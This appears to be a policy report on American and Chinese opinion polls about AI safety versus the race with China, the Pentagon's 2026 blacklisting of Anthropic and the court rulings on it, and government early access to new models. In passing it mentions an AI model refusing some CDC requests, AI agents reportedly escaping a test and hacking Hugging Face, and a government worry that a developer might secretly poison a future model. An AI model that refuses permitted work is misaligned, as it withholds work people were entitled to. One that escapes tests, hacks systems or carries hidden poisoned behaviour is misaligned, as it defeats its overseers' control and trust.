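Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, give more detail on the Chicago Council and Carter Center survey, which reached 1,002 adults by phone. They warn that it is hard to draw a representative sample in China, that the media are closed, and that people may censor themselves. In the survey's defense, they note that other organizations have found similar patterns. This agreement eases worries about any one sample, but not about self-censorship, because people who hide their views from one pollster would probably hide them from the next.

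Two results suggest that respondents weren't just giving patriotic answers. More said the United States had the stronger economy (37%) than said China did (32%). The share calling the United States a friend of China also rose from 13% to 20% after the two governments announced a trade deal on May 12, 2025.

But answers may also depend on the news. The Tsinghua researchers gave some respondents news reports to read before they rated the United States out of 100. The average rating was 48 after positive reports and 35 after negative ones, compared with 41 among people who read no reports. Where the state controls the media, a survey may partly measure what people have recently seen or heard in that media.

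The broad pattern is more reliable than any exact percentage. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* surveyed 2,506 people between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 73% saw the United States as a threat, mainly because of Taiwan and trade. This fits the Tsinghua finding that trade matters more to people than technology. Answers about China's own government call for much more caution.

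### Belief in a race and the facts of it

Polls on who is ahead in AI measure people's impressions. The best public models are American, so by that standard the most common answer in Pew's survey was wrong, although "more advanced" could also mean ahead in using AI.

Mistaken beliefs about who leads in AI can still affect policy. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, warned in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of an early survey of American opinion, that exaggerating China's AI capability could worsen tensions between the two countries. One might expect people who think their country is behind to be the most eager to catch up.

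In Pew's figures, by contrast, the groups more likely to say China was ahead cared less about American leadership. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43% to 30%), but much less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important. Women were more likely than men to say China was ahead (41% to 31%), and they also cared less about leading (36% to 50%). Because these figures compare groups, people who think China is ahead might still care more about leading than others in their own group. But the figures give little reason to think that telling Americans they are behind will make them want to develop AI faster.

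## When polls set safety against staying ahead of China

Between September 13 and 16, 2026, pollsters twice asked Americans to weigh caution about AI against speed. In one poll, 76% of likely voters put safety first and 12% innovation. In the other, people split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Opinion can't have changed that much in four days, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions.

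### Two polls in one week

The split result is from the Politico Poll, which Public First ran online among 2,064 adults on September 13–15, days after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Politico added these up and reported that 63% saw a real possibility of it, although the largest of the three groups called the risk only "moderate".

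Politico also asked whether AI development should pause, and 48% said that AI was "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Harris voters favored a pause by 58% to 28%. Trump voters favored it by 44% to 40%, a lead that could easily be chance in a subgroup.

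Neither of those options involved another country. When Politico asked about foreign competition, caution seems to have lost its clear lead. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that people were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind". Trump voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Goddard gives no percentages, so one side may still have been a few points ahead.

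The 76% is from *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page set of results from a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16. The question was "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", and the possible answers were safety, innovation and not sure. Even Republicans chose safety over innovation by 73% to 18%. But the question didn't mention a rival country or any downside to choosing safety, which made safety an easy choice, and "safety" could mean protecting children, jobs or the human race. The next question was which of the two Trump prioritized, and 55% said innovation and 13% said safety, so the aim may have been to show a gap between voters and the president.

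The document names no sponsor. The most likely one is the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants more cautious AI development. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll that also surveyed 1,007 likely voters from web panels, with the same weighting targets and use of attention checks. This evidence is circumstantial, because a polling company may use the same methods for several clients.

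### The wordings side by side

Other pollsters have asked similar questions. Fox News has the best sample, because it draws voters at random from a national voter file. It asked 1,001 voters in December 2025 (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*) and asked a related question in May 2026. Gallup asked one in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, and the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) cites the result. The polling company Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 (*How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*) and 2,702 on April 3–7, 2026 (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). TIME reported an older question that the AI Policy Institute asked in June 2024.

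The table gives the wordings in shortened form, with exact words in quotation marks.

| Poll | Cautious choice | Other choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | "Safety" | "Innovation" | 76% to 12% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Regulation should put protecting the public first | It should put promoting innovation first | 80% to 19% |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US | Develop it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
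| Gallup, 2025 (Public Citizen) | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Not reported | 80% for rules |
| Change Research, March 2025 | "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | Fewer rules, even if AI becomes riskier | 62% to 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter rules, even if the US may lose its lead to China | Not reported | Majority for rules |
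| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 (TIME) | Use the US lead to stop any country from building powerful AI | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
| Politico, September 2026 (The Express Tribune) | Pause, because AI is "good enough" | Continue, because of the benefits | 48% to 31% |
| Politico, September 2026 (Goddard) | Slow down and potentially fall behind | Not reported | Split |

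### What "China" and "fall behind" do

Mentioning China doesn't seem to change poll answers much on its own. Fox News got almost the same result in December, when the argument for speed was staying ahead of countries like China, as in May, when it was promoting innovation. The comparison is rough because the May question was about regulation and the December one was about development. Still, if mentioning China frightened many voters into wanting speed, more of them should have favored it in December.

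A poll by America's New Majority Project, whose reports sort voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it, with almost no difference between the parties. The poll also raised the possibility that limits at home could let China become the world leader. The project found a modest effect, concluding that this threat can soften support for restrictions but that rapid development remains a minority position.

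The December Fox News question included a reason to develop AI quickly but no downside to caution, so voters could choose careful development and still assume that the United States would stay ahead. The AI Policy Institute's 2024 question went further, because its cautious option had the United States use its lead to hold everyone else back. Someone who wanted both safety and American dominance would naturally have picked that option, so the 50% who did weren't giving anything up to China.

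To choose caution in Politico's poll, respondents had to accept that their country might fall behind, and the majority for caution disappeared. But Change Research's April question included a similar drawback, and a majority still chose stricter rules. Even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it. Swartz gives no percentages for this question either, so the majority could be slim. The possibility of losing the lead may matter a lot, but it can't fully explain why the two polls differ.

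### Why "rules" do better than "slow down"

The polls' results probably differ partly because Change Research asked about rules, while Politico asked about slowing down. People want rules for many reasons, such as privacy or their children's safety, and they may doubt that rules would make the country lose its lead. Respondents who doubt this can ignore the part of the question that begins with "even if". The risk of losing the lead is much harder to ignore in a question about slowing down, because the proposal itself is to go slower. The polls also differ in date and sample.

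CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), another September poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Politico's poll asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, with no option for slowing down or for continuing under strict rules. About a fifth of its respondents picked neither option.

In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depended on the alternative offered. The ban would last until research proved the systems safe. Voters preferred it to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The same people answered both questions on the same days, yet a campaigner could quote either result alone to claim that Americans do, or do not, want to halt AI.

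The institute ran a cleaner version of this comparison with local data centers, using identical wording for the ban each time. The share choosing a ban fell 19 points, from 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules to 38% when the alternative included guardrails. Neither version mentioned China. Many people who choose a pause in a poll may be rejecting the other option more than asking for AI development to stop.

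Security language can also make oversight more attractive to Republicans. In the same poll, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported national-security testing of the most capable models. But when asked whether government or companies should lead on safety standards, more Democrats (67%) than Republicans (61%) chose the government. Fear of foreign threats may therefore lead some voters to accept a stronger government role that they would dislike if it were described differently.

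### Wanting both safety and the lead

Many voters want both of the things that these questions set against each other. In Change Research's March 2025 survey, 62% wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation, and 65% thought it was worthwhile to try to preserve the American lead over China, so at least 27% held both views. The conflict should be sharpest for Republicans, since 80% of them valued the lead, compared with 53% of Democrats.

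Results on knowledge of AI are consistent with this. In RAND's survey, people who said they were familiar with AI cared more about American leadership. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. The two surveys measured knowledge differently and covered different countries, but neither suggests that learning about AI leads people to support only leadership in AI or only regulation.

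Some headlines about AI safety and competition with China are misleading. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that wants to protect artists' work from AI companies. More people supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. But the poll seems to have measured support for each goal separately. When people have to choose, a goal with broad but mild support can lose to one that fewer people support more strongly, so we can't tell from these figures which goal people would give up.

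Some people might accept a slowdown if China slowed down too. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who gave moment-by-moment reactions to messages about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. The groups were small, but this suggests that the men objected to the United States slowing down by itself.

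None of the questions in the table offers a joint slowdown. The AI Policy Institute's closest question was about international coordination on standards, which 55% supported and 26% opposed, but the institute's chart describes this as coordination with allies. Support for a deal with China would also depend on whether people thought China would keep to it.

### Experiments with messages about the race

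Comparing polls can only suggest how a word affects people's answers, because the polls differ in other ways. A survey experiment tests this better by randomly assigning respondents to groups, giving each group a different message and asking everyone the same questions. The groups are alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the message must be the cause.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment of this kind in 2018, as part of the GovAI survey of American opinion. All 2,000 respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. A control group then went straight to the questions, while the other three groups each read a short news article:

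- The nationalist article argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council, which advises the president.
- The arms race article warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

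Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment, by 27% according to GovAI, which doesn't explain what this is a percentage of. The figure probably refers to a change in average agreement, and it doesn't mean that 27% of people changed sides. The article didn't clearly raise support for cooperation. The nationalist and Hawking articles changed neither answer. About 12% to 14% of each group answered "don't know" to each statement, according to *Appendix C* of the survey report, so the articles don't seem to have worked by making people unsure.

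The Hawking article contained the same warning about war as the Musk article but had no clear effect, so these results don't establish that such warnings are effective and appeals to national pride are not. The difference between the two articles could come from Musk's name, the idealistic tone of the Hawking quotation, or chance. Three articles and two statements make six possible effects. If none were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

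Even the control group had read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how people react when they first hear about the race. It shows only that an official's call to stay ahead, in the nationalist article, had little added effect once people had heard about the race.

The experiment's most useful result may be that support for arming was almost unrelated to support for cooperating, whichever article people read. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and the correlation between their answers was only −0.05. A correlation of −1 would mean that the more someone favored one policy, the less they favored the other, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. So most people didn't treat the two policies as opposites, which fits the later polls in which voters wanted both rules and a lead over China.

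GovAI also reports that readers of the Musk article were more likely to see the two policies as incompatible, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the control group. With about 500 people in each group, the gap would need to be about 0.12 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and it was 0.06.

### Newer experiments

No one seems to have directly repeated this experiment in 2025 or 2026. This is a serious gap, because most Americans had never used a chatbot like ChatGPT in 2018. Newer experiments test related questions.

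In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a 2025 conference poster, Zhang and Zu tested whether a technology's ownership affects how people want the government to treat it. In a pilot, 199 Americans read about a technology that was either highly advanced or average and either American or foreign. Foreign owners were described as friends or competitors, and as democracies or non-democracies. Respondents then rated whether the government should restrict or encourage the technology's use. Foreign ownership lowered the rating by 0.58 points, a fairly large effect of about half a standard deviation.

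How advanced the technology was made almost no difference (0.02 points), but with so few participants the true effect could be up to about 0.3 points in either direction. The results on friendly countries are hard to use because one table on the poster shows their technology rated above that of competitors, while another seems to imply the reverse. Even the effect of foreign ownership was no longer statistically significant in a second version of the analysis. The researchers plan to survey 2,200 people in each of the United States and China, which would be much more informative. The pilot gives some reason to think that people object to foreign technology, but the researchers didn't ask whether people would take risks to beat it.

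In its July focus groups, Engagious told participants that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's AI agents breaking out of a test and hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

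This is plausible, since a real incident is harder to dismiss than a prediction from someone who sells the product. But Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two messages, and it made other changes to the script, any of which could have helped. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction.

### From answers to votes

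Even a well-run survey experiment measures only how one message affects people who have just read it. Outside a survey, voters hear rival messages, often from politicians they already like or dislike, and they forget most of them. An effect measured minutes after reading may not last a week. Zhang and Dafoe's experiment gives no evidence of how long the Musk article's effect lasted.

Some researchers have tried to measure effects on voting more directly. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. They randomly assigned each respondent a description of a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions, then asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

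Backing liability for AI companies that harm children helped candidates of both parties. Backing a block on state AI laws made little difference among Republican-leaning voters nationally, but it lost candidates support among those in Michigan and Louisiana. None of the three positions was about China. Toscano and Stone advise taking reported vote changes "with a grain of salt". Random assignment makes it fair to compare the positions, but it can't show that anyone would really switch parties over them.

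The same survey did include a statement about winning by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, who said the United States must "do everything we can to help our companies win" and cut red tape. Respondents weren't told who said it; 35% agreed and 21% disagreed, so over 40% took neither side. They saw this statement alongside others, so the result doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

Most voters may also care too little about AI for their answers to affect elections much. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two. They may think politicians can't prevent it, or they may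 not believe their own answer strongly enough to act on it. Either way, a politician who favors speed over safety probably risks fewer votes than one would expect from the 76% who chose safety.

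## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Department of War told Anthropic to drop its bans on military use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which kill without a human decision. Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted it. The dispute is the best American evidence of what a government can do to an AI company that refuses its demands, since polls can only measure how much people fear such pressure. Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the blacklisting was legal.

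### How a supplier became a "supply-chain risk"

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on August 27, has the fullest account of the dispute, and the government didn't contest most of the facts in it. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser rules than the public and could use Claude for offensive hacking and some intelligence work, but their terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

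In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that existing surveillance law wasn't written for what AI makes possible, so a lawful use could still go too far. He also argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for weapons, where mistakes could be so grave. Better models might resolve his objection about weapons, but resolving the one about surveillance would probably require new laws.

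Defense Secretary Hegseth's January memo then required "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to justify both threats, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as indispensable.

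Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began to stop using Claude within days. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried. The company estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they took full effect.

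Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the outcome. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, came out of a 2011 defense bill, and companies can challenge its use in a federal trial court. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under that law, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

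| | 2011 law (§ 3252) | 2018 law (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

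The difference in wording mattered a lot. Congress passed the older law because it was worried about attacks through a globalized technology industry. In its 2012 instructions, the department described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Using such a law against an American company over a contract term is an example of how powers that a country creates out of fear of foreigners can strengthen the government at home.

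### The first rulings

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2011 law. The military remained free to switch from Claude to another supplier, as it had been before the dispute.

The D.C. Circuit took a different view on April 8, when it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military gets AI during an active conflict. Fox News reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness". This was an overstatement, because the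 judges had decided only whether the designation would stay in force during the case. They also thought Anthropic was likely to suffer some irreparable harm, so they sped up the case.

From then on, Anthropic was free of one designation and subject to the other. This explains why Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" even though a judge had ruled against the designation (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*).

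### Lin's ruling against the government

In August the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove this kind of retaliation, a company must show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have done the same thing anyway.

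Lin found that the government hadn't shown this. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the department granted the company a high security clearance and raised no supply-chain concern. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that it wouldn't have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought the continued talks were evidence against the government, because officials who truly feared sabotage wouldn't have been close to signing a new contract with Anthropic.

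The technical case for the designation had also failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But the government didn't rebut evidence that a deployed model stays fixed and that Anthropic can't access it. The department and its cloud providers also test every new version before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect, so the only remaining basis for the designation was the department's distrust of Anthropic.

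The designation also broke several procedural rules. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand, and nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered less drastic measures, which the law requires him to consider. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government admitted that no law allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

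Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* said that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Less than a month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. According to CCIA, they took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something. On this reading, a company poses a supply-chain risk, whatever its motives, if it might shape a product so that the product won't do what the military wants. The judges said they had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

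Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the majority answered the technical evidence. The majority reasoned that even if Anthropic can't change a deployed model, it shapes each new version through training, and the department can't use old versions forever. That is true of every AI developer. Anthropic stood out because it had openly said there were things it didn't want Claude to do.

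The majority also ruled that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, rather than for its views on AI safety. It said the need for speed justified acting without advance notice and hearing from Anthropic afterwards. Anthropic had since received and responded to the department's evidence, and Hegseth had rejected the company's request for reconsideration on June 3.

The two courts disagree about why Hegseth acted, but they don't contradict each other on the laws themselves. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in the 2011 law. Hegseth's motive is hard to settle because Amodei announced Anthropic's refusal in a public statement, so the refusal and the company's speech were partly the same event.

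In the majority's favor, Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, and Hegseth had tied his threat to a contract term two days before that statement. But Michael explicitly complained in his memo about Anthropic's conduct in the press, which supports Lin's view. The breadth of the response also looks more like punishment, since a disagreement over military contracts doesn't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude. The courts may disagree partly because Lin was judging Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit was judging only a designation.

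### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority about what the 2018 law means. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so should cover only subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had been open about its limits from the start.

Henderson also pointed out that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce a limit that the department found unreasonable would count as a risk. Whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or face the same label.

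She seems to have the better argument about the text. If "manipulate" covers any control over how a product works, Congress had little reason to list sabotage and malice as well. The best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had "an adversary", which suggests it wanted a broader law. But a law can cover more people without covering honest disagreements over a contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

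The judges' backgrounds don't fully predict their votes. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and President Biden appointed Lin. But President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, who called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) noted.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases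 are weak evidence for a prediction. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

### Should a supplier be able to limit the military?

Americans elect the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that writes the laws those forces must follow, but they don't elect Anthropic's executives. If a supplier can forbid lawful uses of a vital technology, its executives' opinions partly determine what soldiers can do. People who like Anthropic's two limits might feel differently about a supplier that refused to let its AI help defend an ally.

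*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. He accepts that judges should review national security claims, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier taking on critical military work while reserving control over lawful uses.

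Some evidence suggested that this could cause trouble in practice. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would be unworkable in combat. In January an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In 2025 Claude also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency.

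Each example has a weakness. Anthropic did nothing to stop the January operation, and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to it. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The military would need to ask for an exception only if it wanted to do one of the two things Anthropic's terms ruled out.

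The argument for military control mostly supports buying AI from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch. The D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that switching might not be enough, because contractors also build Claude into what they sell to the military, and checking every use would be slow and uncertain. That is a reasonable case for keeping Claude out of defense systems, but it doesn't justify stopping a defense contractor from using Claude for unrelated work or banning it across the civilian government.

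### Should the state be able to punish a refusal?

A promise to use AI lawfully protects people only as well as the law does. If Amodei is right that the law hasn't caught up with AI surveillance, a supplier's refusal to help is one of the few safeguards until Congress acts. That safeguard disappears if the government can threaten a company's survival for refusing. It could also disappear quietly if other companies see one threatened and decide never to refuse.

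Trade associations told Lin that their members already feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing how AI could go wrong. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic.

Limits set by a company are still an unreliable protection, because the company can abandon them under commercial pressure. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Lin's account doesn't mention any plan by the department to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. The dispute was about who could rule those uses out, so it isn't evidence that the government was about to start them.

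The government therefore has a strong case for refusing to buy Claude, a debatable one for keeping it out of defense contractors' military work, and a weak one for anything beyond that. It would be better for Congress to set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons than for a defense secretary and a chief executive to decide them in a contract negotiation.

### What the public thinks about company limits

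Polls from the weeks around the deadline suggest that the public sided more with Anthropic than with the Pentagon. In a Morning Consult poll on February 25, the day after Hegseth set his deadline, two-thirds of respondents said companies have a responsibility to limit the use of their products. According to a YouGov headline, "many" Americans thought AI companies should be able to limit the military's use of their tools, although "many" may not mean most.

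In YouGov's survey on technology from the same weeks, 76% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on government surveillance. But 77% of Republicans trusted the military to use technology responsibly, compared with 47% of Democrats, so the parties would probably disagree about how far a company should be able to restrict the military's use of it.

Anthropic's two limits may also have different kinds of support. Republicans in Data for Progress's poll were more willing to compel companies to help with military operations than with analyzing citizens' data. This doesn't mean they wanted fully autonomous weapons, which were the least popular military use of AI in the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues.

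Someone could support Anthropic's right to set limits and still think that Hegseth was right to end the contract. A more useful poll would ask separately about ending a contract, banning a company from all defense work, and banning it from all government work.

### How much power the government gained

Under the September ruling, the defense secretary can exclude an American company from the military's supply chain because it openly insists on a contract limit. The secretary doesn't need evidence of bad intent and, in urgent cases, can hear the company's side after excluding it. This gives the secretary a lot of power over any company that depends on defense work. The full court could still reduce that power if it rehears the case.

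The government has had much less success extending the punishment beyond defense. Lin ruled against both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. It isn't clear how much damage those measures would have done without her injunction. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was already in force.

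Anthropic also kept both limits despite the pressure, so the department did not get what it originally wanted. This may be partly because the government still needed the company. In April, weeks after the designation, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Around that time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. A company whose product was easier to replace would have been in a much weaker position.

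All of this concerns the government's power to shut a company out. The power to make a company hand over its technology would be far greater. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but didn't, so no court has had to decide whether the government can force an AI company to supply a model without the company's limits.

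## Government access to new models and public ownership of AI companies

The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic was about how the government could use a model it had bought. A government can also gain control by getting new models before the public does, or by owning part of the company that builds them. The Trump administration arranged early access in June 2026, and the arrangement is officially voluntary. Public ownership is only an idea, but President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have both promoted versions of it.

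### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems by itself. Anthropic didn't release it to the public, but shared it with about 50 organizations so they could patch their own software. When the company proposed adding another 70, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. Officials were therefore trying to influence who could use a frontier model before they had a formal process for doing so.

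The White House had avoided guardrails to beat China, but it then changed course sharply. In early May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a draft executive order under which developers would voluntarily share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release.

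On May 21 Trump put the order on hold, saying he didn't want to "do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had led a last-minute push against the order. According to Semafor, they were supported by officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who wanted AI to develop as fast as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the government most wanted to see, had both indicated that they supported the order.

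Trump signed a revised version of the order on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes from the earlier text. The revision cut the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and gave the commerce secretary a role in the consultations. Fear of a rival helped to weaken the government's power over AI companies here, though it had been a reason to strengthen that power in the Pentagon's dispute.

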